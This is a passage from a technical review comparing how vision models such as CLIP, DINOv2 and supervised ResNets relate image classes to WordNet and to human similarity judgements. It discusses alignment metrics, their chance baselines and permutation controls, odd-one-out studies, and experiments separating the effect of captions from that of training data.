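| CLIP with a ResNet-50 | 57.9% | 6.33 | 2.66 |
| CLIP with a larger ResNet | 64.1% | 6.17 | 2.21 |

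CLIP makes more mistakes than the supervised networks, but its mistakes are milder on average. The supervised ResNet-50's average mistake is like confusing two things within a category of 93 classes, compared with 80 classes for CLIP's ResNet-50.

CLIP's average severity might be lower because it makes more mistakes. Per 1,000 pictures, CLIP gets 421 wrong and the supervised ResNet-50 gets 267. Suppose CLIP made the same 267 mistakes, plus 154 on pictures that ResNet-50 only just got right. If those 154 had an average severity of 5.96, about the same as confusing two birds, the average over all 421 would equal CLIP's score. But more mistakes don't always mean milder ones. ResNet-18 makes more mistakes than ResNet-50, and they are also more severe.

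Shi and colleagues also calculated severity from all the probabilities a model assigns, not just its top answer. CLIP does worse than the supervised ResNet-50 on this measure, at 9.38 against 7.01. They advise against comparing the two kinds of model this way, because the result depends on how sharply each model concentrates its probabilities.

CLIP's mistakes also depend on its text encoder. It classifies a picture by comparing it with captions that contain the class names, so the caption embeddings affect which wrong class it predicts. Shi and colleagues rewrote the captions in the form "A, which is a type of B, which is a type of C", and accuracy improved for every model they tested. Listing the broader categories without stating how they were related helped less, as did naming random categories as the parents. The image embeddings stayed the same throughout, so milder mistakes from CLIP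 don't necessarily mean that its image encoder has learned a better hierarchy.

The researchers mainly wanted to predict how well a model copes with unfamiliar pictures. On ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings, the absolute correlation with accuracy was 0.96 for average severity but only 0.52 for ImageNet accuracy. They then replaced WordNet with hierarchies made by clustering the class centroids of each of the 75 models. The correlations on ObjectNet were still between 0.89 and 0.95. On sketches, WordNet did clearly better, at 0.90 against an average of 0.77 for the clustered hierarchies. So a good result with this measure doesn't always depend on WordNet's taxonomy, since a model's own grouping of the classes can work nearly as well.

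### An early comparison between models

Devillers, Choksi and colleagues (2021), in *Does language help generalization in vision models?*, compared models with one another instead of with WordNet. They made a table of distances between the 1,000 ImageNet classes for each of twelve vision models, all built around a ResNet-50. Four of the models, including CLIP, had learned from images or video with text, and the other eight from labelled pictures. The researchers also made tables for the language models BERT and GPT-2 and for CLIP's text encoder.

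For a vision model, the distance between classes i and j was

d(i, j) = ‖ (m_i − m_j) / √(s_i²/n_i + s_j²/n_j) ‖

where m is a class centroid, s is the standard deviation of the class's embeddings and n is the number of pictures. Dividing by the spread means that two classes count as further apart if their pictures overlap less. Language models produced only one vector per class, from the phrase "a photo of" followed by the class name, so there the researchers used the plain distance.

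Devillers and colleagues correlated the tables and drew a dendrogram of the models. The vision-only models joined one another at a distance below 0.2. The four models trained with text were further away, and the language models were furthest. They concluded that training with text had changed how the models related classes but had not moved them towards the language models.

The gap between the groups may reflect their training data more than language. All the vision-only models had trained on ImageNet or an extended or altered version of it, while the others had used everyday captioned photos, instructional videos or pictures from the web. The comparison also included no self-supervised model, which could have shown how much class relations change when a model trains without labels or text.

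A second test pointed towards the amount of data. The researchers fixed the vectors of 824 words to a vision model's class centroids and trained the vectors of other words around them, using Wikipedia. They then compared the results with people's ratings of how similar pairs of words are. CLIP did well, but so did BiT-M, which had trained only on a large set of labelled pictures. The top six vision models were the six with the largest training sets. (For three of these, the large number came from altering the same 1.3 million pictures many times over.)

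### What unrelated tables score

An alignment of 0.85 sounds high, but even unrelated tables can have a high cosine. Take two tables whose entries are random numbers, drawn independently and evenly from 0 to 1. The average product of two entries is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and the average square of an entry is 1/3. For large tables, the cosine is therefore close to

(1/4) / √(1/3 × 1/3) = 0.75

If the tables have a correlation of r, the expected cosine is 0.75 + 0.25r. A score of 0.85 would correspond to a correlation of 0.40, and a score of 0.82 to 0.28.

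These figures don't apply directly to mini-ImageNet, because neither a network's similarities nor WordNet's are spread evenly. For other distributions, the cosine of two unrelated tables is about

(m_A / q_A) × (m_B / q_B)

where m is a table's average entry and q is the square root of its average squared entry. If the entries of both tables have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, unrelated tables score 0.96. If one of them has a few large entries and many near zero, the score is much lower. Two models can therefore get different scores against WordNet just because one model's similarities are more tightly bunched, even if both rank the classes equally well. DINOv2's lead of 0.03 over CLIP could arise in this way.

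Some WordNet measures are high for almost any pair of classes. One is Wu–Palmer similarity, which divides twice the depth of the two classes' common ancestor by the sum of their depths. A wolf and a fire engine score about 0.3 because both are objects. In *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020), Mopuri, Shaj and Babu found that half of ImageNet's pairs score above 0.4. Without rescaling, a cosine with a table of these scores would start from a high level. Filus and Żarski's rescaling removes that floor, but the entries above it still aren't centred on zero.

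A correlation subtracts each table's average first, so unrelated tables score around zero. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, *A Visual Embedding for the Unsupervised Extraction of Abstract Semantics* (2015) ranked the other 999 by similarity, once with image-based class vectors and once with WordNet. Most of the correlations between the two rankings were between 0.4 and 0.6, well below the 0.8 that Filus and Żarski found for every network. This gap doesn't show that the older vectors matched WordNet less well, because unrelated tables don't score around zero on Filus and Żarski's measure.

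### Two broad groups are almost enough

A high correlation can also be misleading, because most of it may come from one broad distinction. Imagine 100 classes split evenly between two domains, such as animals and artifacts, with ten families of five classes in each domain. The reference similarity is 0.6 for two classes in the same family, 0.3 for two in different families of the same domain, and 0.1 for two in different domains.

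Now take a model that can only tell the domains apart. It gives every pair within a domain a similarity of 1 and every other pair a similarity of 0, so it can't distinguish a wolf from a husky or from a goldfish. Of the 4,950 pairs, 2,500 cross the domains, 2,250 are within a domain but in different families, and only 200 are within a family. The reference similarities average 0.324 within domains and 0.1 across them, with an overall standard deviation of 0.126. With p = 2,450/4,950 as the share of pairs within a domain, Pearson's correlation is

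r = √(p(1 − p)) × (0.324 − 0.1) / 0.126 = 0.89

The model is wrong about every family but still has a correlation of 0.89. Spearman's correlation is higher, at 0.98, because it doesn't measure how much more similar the 200 family pairs are.

The next table adds a model with a similarity of 1 between classes in the same family and 0 otherwise, and a model with random similarities. For the last column, the common ancestor has a depth of 10 for two classes in the same family, 7 for two in different families of the same domain, and 4 otherwise, and I break ties at random.

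| What the model knows | Pearson | Spearman | SAI | Semantic depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full reference | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9.4 |
| Only the domains | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 7.2 |
| Only the families | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 9.1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 5.6 |

The measures rank the partial models differently. The three measures that use the whole table rank the model that captures only the domains higher. Semantic depth ranks the model that captures the families higher, because that model's strongest links are all correct. The index gives nearly the same score to the model that captures all twenty families and the model that captures no class relations.

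Animals and artifacts are easy to tell apart in photographs because fur and grass are common in animal photos, while straight edges and indoor scenes are common in artifact photos. A model could get a high correlation with WordNet from these cues alone. Supervised networks separate the two groups within the first few epochs, so a score that mainly measures this contrast may rise early and then reflect little of what the networks learn afterwards.

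### Trees and blocks

Dendrograms and heat maps don't test whether a hierarchy exists, even though they make one look convincing. Hierarchical clustering joins classes until one group is left, so it produces a tree even from random numbers.

Even random similarities produce a dendrogram that looks like a real taxonomy, with tight pairs at the bottom and loose groups at the top. If the 4,950 similarities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the highest will be above 0.999, so the first two classes to join will look almost identical. Later joins average over more and more pairs, so their heights fall towards 0.5.

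It is also easy to find a reason for a group after seeing it. Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *NBDT*, point out that WordNet places birds closer to cats than to planes, but a bird in the sky looks more like a plane. Either grouping would seem sensible. Filus and colleagues found that one network linked the robin with the stage. They suggested that the two kinds of picture might have similar backgrounds, and that some instruments look like the branches robins sit on. They may be right, but a reader could invent an equally good explanation for many random pairs.

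Spanning trees have a similar problem. In one network, Filus and colleagues traced a path from hunting dog to lion, arctic fox, white wolf and malamute, and called it an intuitive transition. A spanning tree is built from strong links and contains exactly one path between any two classes, so some plausible paths will appear in any reasonable model. We also need to know how many paths were implausible.

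Heat maps of class similarity matrices usually show two large blocks, one for animals and one for artifacts. Filus and Żarski ordered the classes by their place in WordNet. This doesn't create blocks from noise, as sorting by similarity can, but it makes groups that match WordNet's categories easier to see than other groups. Ordering the same classes by typical background or main colour might show equally clear blocks that nobody would notice in the original heat map.

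A visible block is also weak evidence about any single pair. Suppose similarities average 0.55 within domains and 0.45 across them, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The blocks stand out because each domain has 1,225 pairs and viewers average over many cells. But if we pick one pair from within a domain and one from across domains, the cross-domain pair will be more similar about a quarter of the time.

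The classes in a block also don't have to be the same kind of thing. Filus and Żarski examined networks that detect objects in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and found fire hydrants and road signs in the same block as vehicles, though these have little in common except that they all appear in streets.

### Controls

The simplest control is a permutation test. We shuffle the class names in one table, so that the row and column for "husky" might now belong to "teapot", and calculate the score again. The shuffled table keeps all its numbers but loses its connection with the other table. It is important to shuffle whole classes instead of single cells, because the 99 entries for husky all depend on the same centroid. After K shuffles, the p-value is

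p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1)

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, also use the shuffled scores to correct the scale. If τ is the value that only 5 percent of them exceed, a score s becomes

max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

With τ = 0.75, Filus and Żarski's 0.85 would become 0.40. The real threshold for their tables could be higher or lower.

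Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to claims that vision and language models are converging on the same representation. Much of the evidence from measures of overall similarity disappeared, but agreement on which items are nearest neighbours remained. Some measures of overall similarity rise with the number of dimensions even when two representations are unrelated. Chance agreement on nearest neighbours is easy to calculate. If two models each list a class's ten nearest neighbours among 99 others, unrelated lists will share about 10 percent of their entries.

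Choosing the best layer also raises scores, because the highest of many chance results is usually above average. Repeating the choice for every shuffle corrects for this. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) does this with 500 shuffles for each pair of models.

A permutation test only rules out chance. The model that distinguishes only the two domains would pass it easily. The test also can't show whether training produced the relations. An untrained baseline is meant to check this by repeating the measurement on a network with random weights. Such a network still gives similar pictures somewhat similar embeddings, so it can match WordNet to some degree without any training.

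The two controls can lead to opposite conclusions. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compared DINOv2 and DINOv3 with language models on 161 class names, using a score based on shared nearest neighbours. When the researchers read the vision models through a linear classifier trained on ImageNet, the score was 0.140. Shuffling reduced it to 0.014, so the agreement was not due to chance. But when they replaced the weights in the vision models' main layers with random ones and retrained the classifier, the score rose to 0.174. The agreement therefore didn't require anything the vision models had learned. The retrained classifier had seen ImageNet's pictures and labels, which may have been enough to produce the agreement.

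An even simpler baseline uses only pixels. We can average the pictures of each class pixel by pixel, or just record their colours, and compare the resulting table with WordNet. If sharks and rays come out as similar because both are surrounded by blue, colour alone explains that part of the match. Partial correlation can then show whether a model's table matches WordNet beyond what the pixels explain.

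To check whether a model has learned more than the broadest groups, we can calculate the correlation separately within each superclass. Within one domain of the invented example, the model that represents only the domains gives every pair the same similarity, so its correlation is undefined. The model that represents only the families now has a correlation of 1. On ImageNet, we could use the same test to check whether a model places a wolf closer to a husky than to a goldfish, leaving out classes from other superclasses, such as fire engines.

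The comparisons between kinds of training used few of these controls. Filus and colleagues gave WordNet's semantic depth as an upper reference but no chance level. Schwalbe and colleagues compared their trees with random ones, but not with trees from untrained networks. Shi and colleagues tried other hierarchies and random parents in the captions, which tests the role of WordNet but not the role of training. Devillers and colleagues relied on correlations between models and pictures of how the models cluster.

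Filus and Żarski came closest to providing an untrained baseline. They followed supervised networks from the start of training and found that the match with WordNet rose steeply in the first epochs. They also trained a vision transformer with such a high learning rate that it barely learned to classify, and its templates matched WordNet much less closely than those of a successfully trained one. These results show that training matters for supervised templates. They don't provide a baseline for DINOv2 and CLIP, because averaged features from a random network contain information about the pictures, while random templates don't. Without that baseline, or a comparison within animals and within artifacts, the scores of 0.85 and 0.82 can't show which kind of training produces the better hierarchy.

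## Which kind of model comes closest to human judgements of similarity?

Language-supervised models don't always agree with people more than other models do. On the THINGS odd-one-out task, the embeddings of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, match people's choices more often than those of a large version of CLIP. CLIP overtakes AlexNet after a simple transformation changes how much each feature counts in each model, but a classifier trained on enough labels does as well as CLIP.

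### Better classifiers don't agree with people more

Muttenthaler and colleagues ran dozens of models on the task in 2022 and found that a model's ImageNet accuracy barely predicted how often it agreed with people, with a correlation of 0.099. They also built 50,000 triplets from CIFAR-100, each with two pictures from one superclass and a third from another. On these the correlation with ImageNet accuracy was 0.70, so the format of the task doesn't explain the weaker result. Better classifiers are better at finding the two pictures from the same superclass, but people comparing a knife, a table and a candelabra don't go by a fixed list of categories.

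The design of the network also made little difference. Inception-V1 and NASNet-L, two convolutional networks trained with the same loss, are 7 points apart in ImageNet accuracy, yet their choices matched people's on 50.4 and 51.7 percent of triplets. Changing the loss had a larger effect. A ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing was slightly more accurate on ImageNet than a standard one, but its agreement with people was only 45.8 percent, compared with 50.9. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to all the other classes equally. Unlike ordinary cross-entropy, it penalises a network for giving "wolf" a higher probability than "fire engine" when the picture shows a husky, which may be why agreement fell.

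Among self-supervised ResNet-50s, SimCLR and a similar contrastive method, MoCo, scored 47 to 48 percent. SwAV and Barlow Twins, which don't push pairs of pictures apart, scored about 42 percent, though they were more accurate on ImageNet.

The table shows six of the models. Guessing scores 33 percent, and the upper limit is about 67 percent.

| Model | Training data | Accuracy on ImageNet | Agreement with people | Agreement after transformation |
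|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet labels | 56.5% | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 76.9% | 50.9% | 56.0% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B) | ImageNet labels | 77.7% | 38.3% | 50.5% |
| ResNet-50 with SimCLR | ImageNet pictures | 69.7% | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| CLIP (ViT-L) | 400 million captioned pictures | 83.9% | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-G) | 3 billion labelled pictures | 89.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |

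The third row shows how much two classifiers with the same labels can differ. The controlled comparison of designs covered only convolutional networks, so we can't tell whether the transformer's low score comes from its design or its training settings.

### What a linear transformation recovers

The last column comes from a linear probe. The researchers multiplied each embedding x by a matrix W, which makes some directions count more and others less, and used the products S_ij = (Wx_i) · (Wx_j) as similarities. The predicted probability that a person pairs a with b, out of the triplet i, j and k, is then

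p(a, b) = exp(S_ab) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)]

They fitted W to make the human choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights, and tested it on objects left out of the fitting.

*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives an example of the kind of error a transformation might correct. Shown a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish as the odd one out. Most vision models pick the cat, because they rely more on superficial features such as the colour and texture of the background. Suppose an embedding had just two numbers, one for whether the animal is a mammal and one for the background, with the fox at (1, 2), the starfish at (−1, 2) and the cat at (1, −2). The fox's cosine similarity is 0.6 with the starfish and −0.6 with the cat. If W doubles the first number and halves the second, these two similarities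 swap and the starfish becomes the odd one out. This works because the embedding already contained the distinction between mammals and other animals but gave it too little weight. No choice of W would have helped if the embedding had lacked that distinction.

After this step, CLIP and two other models trained on captions, ALIGN and BASIC, agreed with people on about 60 to 61 percent of triplets. The best ImageNet models reached about 57 percent. The same matrices also improved agreement on two other datasets, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity.

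The largest classifier matched human judgements about as closely as the caption models did. It was trained without captions on JFT-3B, a private Google collection of about three billion pictures with roughly 30,000 classes. Captions are therefore not necessary for this level of agreement, though we can't tell from this comparison whether the number of pictures or the range of labels was responsible. More data alone may not close the remaining gap, because caption models trained on anywhere from 400 million to 6.6 billion pictures scored about the same.

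A self-supervised model can also come close. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models, all of them vision transformers, and its 2024 preprint lists the scores. Before any transformation, DINOv2, which learns from pictures alone, agreed with people on 51.2 percent of the THINGS triplets, and SigLIP, which learns from captioned pictures, agreed on 43.2 percent. After a similar transformation, DINOv2 scored 60.5 percent and SigLIP 61.5 percent.

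How well each model matches human judgements varies by concept, which the averages don't show. In the 2022 study, the researchers sorted triplets by which of 45 properties, taken from a statistical model of people's answers, best explained the human choice. Before the transformation, models trained on captions were among the worst on vehicles, where ResNets with a modified classification loss did best. On one of the properties related to animals, the caption models did well and ImageNet models did worst. The transformation made the ranking more consistent across properties, and the caption models and the JFT classifier then led on almost all of them. Their lead was especially large for sports equipment, where ImageNet models did poorly.

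People are also more certain about some triplets than others. On the triplets with the clearest human answer, ImageNet classifiers and self-supervised models made mistakes 10 to 30 percent of the time, while CLIP and the JFT classifier made almost none. These error rates were measured before any transformation, so CLIP's low overall score comes mostly from triplets on which people are less sure.

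### Matching the objects without knowing which is which

Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) suspected that ordinary correlations hide differences between kinds of training. In *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, they compared 27 models with human judgements of the 1,854 THINGS objects. Six models were supervised classifiers, five were self-supervised, five had self-supervised training followed by training on labels, eight were versions of CLIP and three were untrained.

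Ordinary correlations with the table of human judgements differed little among the main groups. They were about 0.4 for supervised classifiers and contrastive models, 0.45 for most models trained both ways and 0.5 for CLIP. The masked autoencoder (MAE) reached only about 0.1.

Training clearly matters for agreement with human judgements, which the comparisons with WordNet couldn't establish for DINOv2 and CLIP. The untrained networks scored below all the supervised, contrastive and CLIP models. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (Vera, 2026) found the same on two sets of human similarity data. An untrained ResNet-50 had a correlation of 0.11 with each, while the trained models other than MAE ranged from 0.39 to 0.70.

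To find finer differences, Takahashi and colleagues removed the information about which object is which. An algorithm then had to pair the model's objects with the human ones using only the distances, much as one might line up two maps of the same towns with the names missing. The method is called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. It looks for the table Γ that minimises

Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

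summed over all i, j, k and l. Here D_ij is the distance between objects i and j according to people, D′_kl is the distance between objects k and l in the model, and Γ_ik is the share of human object i that the algorithm assigns to model object k. Every object has the same total weight.

An invented example with three objects shows how the method can separate two models that look much alike:

| Distance between | People | Model A | Model B |
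|---|---|---|---|
| Husky and wolf | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Husky and fire engine | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Wolf and fire engine | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

For model A, the squared differences under the correct pairing add up to 0.03. Swapping the husky and the wolf raises the sum to 0.05, so the algorithm pairs all three objects correctly. In model B, the wolf is a little closer to the fire engine than the husky is. The correct pairing now gives a sum of 0.05 and the same swap gives 0.03, so the algorithm matches the husky in the human judgements with the wolf in the model. Swapping the husky and the fire engine would give 0.61. The algorithm therefore pairs only one of model B's three objects correctly, but it still matches animals with animals and vehicles with vehicles. The ordinary correlation between model B's distances and the human distances is 0.95, compared with almost 1 for model A.

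The two methods are closely related. If each object has exactly one partner, the squared distances add up to the same total under any pairing, and only the products D_ij D′_kl change. Minimising the cost therefore means finding the relabelling of the model's objects that gives the highest Pearson correlation with the human table. A model fails the test if some wrong labelling gives a higher correlation than the right one. With 1,854 objects, many of them near neighbours, a modest difference in correlation could produce a large difference in matching accuracy.

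The matching rate is the share of objects that the algorithm paired with themselves, which would be about 0.05 percent by chance. The category matching rate is the share paired with any object in the same category, using 20 broad categories such as animals, tools and furniture.

| Measure | CLIP | Supervised classifiers | Contrastive self-supervised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correlation | About 0.5 | About 0.4 | About 0.4 |
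| Objects matched, lowest-cost solution | About 20% for the best models | About 10% for the best models | Chance |
| Categories matched, lowest-cost solution | About 50% for the best models | Above 40% for the best models | About 15% (chance) |
| Categories matched, best solution found | Mostly above 40% | Mostly above 40% | About 25% |

One version of CLIP matched 26.2 percent of the objects, while a SimCLR ResNet-50 matched none. Two larger SimCLR networks reached about 10 percent after further training on ImageNet labels. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that fine-grained agreement with people depends on linguistic information, in which they include labels. But one-hot labels contain no information about what the class names mean, so the SimCLR networks' improvement doesn't require anything specific to language.

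The contrastive models did much better on a simpler test. The researchers grouped each model's objects by hierarchical clustering and compared the groups with people's categories, using a score corrected for chance. SimCLR and SEER (a self-supervised model trained on a billion pictures) scored nearly as high as the supervised classifiers, so they do group animals with animals and tools with tools. To match categories without names, the algorithm also needs the distances between groups to resemble the human ones, and the contrastive models may fall short there.

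The matching rates are less certain than the contrast between them suggests. The algorithm can settle on a poor solution, so the researchers ran it 500 times for each model, but the lowest-cost solution still left many classifiers and CLIP models at chance. Their results improved only when the researchers picked the solution with the most correct matches, which requires knowing the answers. The best CLIP models were trained on some of the smaller caption collections, while those trained on the largest did worse. A score at chance may therefore mean that the search failed, not that the model's similarities differ from human ones. Comparing the cost of the solution it found with the cost of the correct pairing would help to distinguish these explanations.

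The result also depends on which models were compared. The self-supervised group didn't include DINO or DINOv2, and four of its five models learned only from ImageNet's pictures. Even the smallest caption collection named in the study, Conceptual 12M, is about ten times as large as ImageNet. But more pictures alone aren't enough, since SEER learned from far more than Conceptual 12M contains and still matched at most 1.5 percent of the objects.

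### Are broad relations easier than narrow ones?

Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) concluded that vision models represent relations between closely related things fairly well, but relations between very different things much less systematically. In a standard vision transformer, for example, lizards were close to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. This seems to contradict Takahashi and colleagues, who found that self-supervised models captured broad categories but not fine distinctions.

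The evidence in the 2025 study comes from Levels, a new odd-one-out test that uses ImageNet pictures. Each triplet shows three different classes, three pictures from the same class, or two pictures from one class and a third from another. The researchers first merged closely related classes into 717 groups so that dogs and birds wouldn't dominate. They collected answers from 473 people, five for each triplet, and scored models against the majority choice. The table gives the scores for four vision transformers of the same size. The last row shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

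| | Three classes | Three classes, after transformation | One class | Two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised on ImageNet | 36.1% | 41.0% | 46.0% | 88.7% |
| DINO | 52.4% | 57.8% | 62.9% | 90.1% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 66.1% | 57.7% | 89.7% |
| SigLIP | 46.9% | 68.2% | 53.4% | 82.0% |
| People | 61.9% | – | 65.9% | 89.2% |

(A model can score higher than people because the majority choice is more predictable than any one person's answer.)

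Most of the apparent conflict comes from the two studies using "coarse" and "fine" to mean different things. Takahashi's clustering test measures whether animals are grouped with other animals. The Levels test with three classes often depends on relations between categories. If there were 20 equally common categories, over 85 percent of random triplets would contain three different ones. Grouping lizards with animals, canoes with vehicles and lemons with food doesn't determine which of the three is the odd one out. A model could form perfect clusters but arrange them arbitrarily and do badly on this test. It would still do well on triplets with two classes, as the self-supervised models did.

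"Fine" also has two meanings. For Takahashi and colleagues, it means distinguishing each object from 1,853 others, such as a lemon from a lime. In Levels, it means comparing three pictures of the same kind of thing, such as three lemons. A model could be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other.

The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, self-supervised models group things into sensible categories but don't fully reproduce the human relations between those categories. The studies disagree more about supervised classifiers, which did well in Takahashi's tests but scored close to chance on the Levels triplets with three classes. The classifier in Levels may not be typical, since it scored 34.9 percent on THINGS, far below the 50.9 percent of an ordinary ResNet-50 in the 2022 study.

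The choice of layer could explain some of this gap. In the 2022 study, classifiers trained with ordinary cross-entropy agreed with people more in their final class scores than in the layer before, which the 2025 study used. The best layer can also depend on the kind of training. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (2026) reports that transformers trained on images and text matched people's perception of shapes best in their middle layers, while convolutional networks did so in the last layer. The result for shapes may not carry over to objects, because on THINGS, late layers matched human judgements better than early ones in the models that Muttenthaler and colleagues checked.

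Whether DINOv2 or SigLIP agrees more with human judgements depends on the transformation, as it did on THINGS. On triplets with three classes, DINOv2 leads by more than 10 points before the transformation, and SigLIP leads by 2 points after it. SigLIP's embedding therefore contains slightly more of the information people use to compare different kinds of things, but cosine similarity gives it too little weight.

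Training a model on human judgements nearly removes such differences. The researchers used a larger SigLIP, transformed to fit the THINGS choices, as a teacher. It chose the odd one out in ten million ImageNet triplets, and other models then learned to reproduce its similarities. They all scored between 65.7 and 68.6 percent on triplets with three classes. The supervised transformer in the table rose from 36.1 to 67.7 percent. The same model reached 56.2 percent with an untransformed SigLIP as its teacher, so about 20 points of its gain came from copying SigLIP and another 11.5 from the human choices.

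### Do the human judgements favour models trained with language?

The people who made these judgements know what the objects are called, and THINGS leaves out objects that people couldn't name reliably. Takahashi and colleagues argue that showing people three different objects encourages them to compare meanings instead of appearances, which would favour CLIP and supervised classifiers over models that learn from pictures alone.

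A smaller comparison is consistent with this. *Language modulates vision* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared MoCo, a supervised ResNet-50 and CLIP, all with the same network design. The human data were ratings of 95 common objects and of 14 fruits and vegetables, plus the THINGS choices. CLIP agreed most with people, followed by the supervised network and then MoCo. The order was the same for what each model explained beyond the other two. However, people rated similarity in meaning, which may have helped CLIP, and CLIP had also learned from far more pictures than an ImageNet classifier.

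Triplets from a single class partly test whether names explain some of SigLIP's strength elsewhere, because a shared name can't help anyone choose between three pictures of lemons. On these Levels triplets, DINO was the best model at 62.9 percent, close to the 65.9 percent for people. SigLIP scored 53.4 percent, as we would expect if names do explain some of its strength elsewhere.

Another set of ratings makes that explanation less convincing. People compared pictures within a broad category such as animals, fruits or furniture, where names can differ. Before the transformation, the average correlation with their ratings was 0.47 for DINO, 0.46 for DINOv2 and 0.33 for SigLIP. The self-supervised models therefore also led on some comparisons where names could have helped, which counts against a general rule that fine-grained agreement with people requires language.

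Brain recordings provide evidence without asking people which objects are similar. Chen and colleagues scanned 33 stroke patients while they looked at pictures of fruits and vegetables and judged whether each one is typically red. They then measured how well each model's similarities matched the activity in a part of the brain that recognises objects. The more intact the connection between this area and a language region in the left hemisphere, the stronger the match with CLIP (a correlation of 0.41) and the weaker the match with MoCo (−0.50). The corresponding connection in the right hemisphere showed no such effect.

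If the connection itself causes this pattern, part of CLIP's resemblance to people comes from the influence of language on human vision. The study is small and uses only 14 kinds of food. Because the damage wasn't random, other differences between the patients could also contribute.

Whether this makes the comparison unfair depends on its purpose. A model meant to predict how adults will answer should capture the influence of names. But to find out whether pictures alone can produce a human-like hierarchy, it would help to have judgements from people who don't yet know the names. Takahashi and colleagues suggest comparing self-supervised models with infants.

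It is also getting harder to say which models have learned without language. DINOv3 was trained without captions, but in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, its two largest versions connected printed words with the things they name. Their similarities between words were also closer to those of text encoders than the other image models' were. They may have learned this from pictures that contain writing. Size isn't the whole explanation, because the smaller of the two connected words with the matching classes about twice as strongly as the larger model it was distilled from. These tests don't compare DINOv3 with human similarity judgements, but if it matched them better than DINOv2 does, the improvement might not have come from visual experience alone.

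### Human similarity depends on the question

How similar two things seem to people is not fixed. In the experiments that Vera reanalysed, 520 adults saw one or three examples of what a new word named, then chose which of 24 pictures the word could also name. Within the category of the examples, people were less likely to choose a picture the further its embedding was from the average embedding of the examples. This held for all eight trained models. The slope was steepest for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, ahead of SigLIP and an open version of CLIP, though slopes are only roughly comparable between models. An untrained network also showed the relationship, and more strongly than MAE did.

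Distance didn't explain how the choice of examples changed people's answers. When all three examples were of one narrow kind, such as Dalmatians, people extended the word to only 1.1 percent of the more distant members of the broad category, such as other animals. When the examples were three different animals, people extended it to 77.5 percent. The average distance between the examples and the other animals differed only modestly between the two cases, and no single cutoff on any trained model's distances reproduced the full effect.

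Context similarly influences odd-one-out judgements. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) used judgements that people made in relation to a reference picture. One triplet shows a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. A model that ignores the reference picture picks the dog as the odd one out, since the cart and the canoe are both vehicles. When the reference picture was a deer, people picked the canoe instead, grouping the horse with the dog.

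Born and colleagues therefore let the reference picture c change the similarity between two pictures:

s(i, j | c) = x_iᵀ A_c x_j

A small network computes the matrix A_c from the reference picture's embedding, so the model can give more weight to animal features when the reference is a deer. This improved accuracy by up to 15 percent over a model without context, with gains for DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised transformer. An ordinary class similarity matrix has a single value for the cart and the canoe, so it can't reflect both that people pair them as vehicles and that they separate them when thinking of a deer.

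## Is it the language, or the images and labels that come with it?

A public CLIP model differs from a model trained on ImageNet in several ways. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pictures for 32 epochs, or 12.8 billion views. The original DINO was trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures for 300 epochs, or 384 million views. CLIP's pictures also show far more kinds of things than ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and each was included because someone had published it with text. If CLIP relates huskies and wolves differently from DINO, any of these differences could be the reason. The classifier that agreed with people as well as CLIP did was trained without captions, but it used three billion labelled pictures.

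To isolate the effect of captions, researchers can train two models on the same pictures and give the captions to only one of them.

### The same pictures with and without captions

*Data or Language Supervision* describes an experiment of this kind. The researchers took 10 million pictures from DataComp, a collection of captioned web images, and trained two vision transformers of the same design on them for 20 epochs. One learned by CLIP's method and the other by DINO's, without the captions. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each model's embeddings and measured its accuracy. They did the same for the public versions of both models:

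| Model | Training pictures | ImageNet | Cars | Birds | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 10 million from the web | 65.8% | 74.7% | 52.3% | 78.7% |
| DINO | The same 10 million | 66.4% | 54.1% | 43.0% | 80.7% |
| Public CLIP | 400 million from the web | 79.5% | 80.8% | 74.9% | 89.7% |
| Public DINO | 1.28 million from ImageNet | 76.1% | 61.2% | 71.0% | 83.2% |

When models were trained on the same pictures, adding captions made almost no difference on ImageNet. Captions raised the score by 20.6 points on cars and 9.3 on birds, but on flowers DINO, which was trained without captions, scored 2 points higher. Web captions often give a car's make and model, which would connect photos of different cars of that model. Colour and petal shape help to identify flowers, which may be why DINO does well on them. The experiment doesn't test these explanations.

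The choice of pictures mattered too. DINO scored 28 points higher on birds when trained on ImageNet than on the web pictures, although ImageNet has only about an eighth as many pictures. ImageNet's 59 bird classes are a likely reason, but the public ImageNet model was also trained on nearly twice as many views. For cars, the captions seem to matter more than the pictures, since CLIP leads DINO by about 20 points in both pairs of models.

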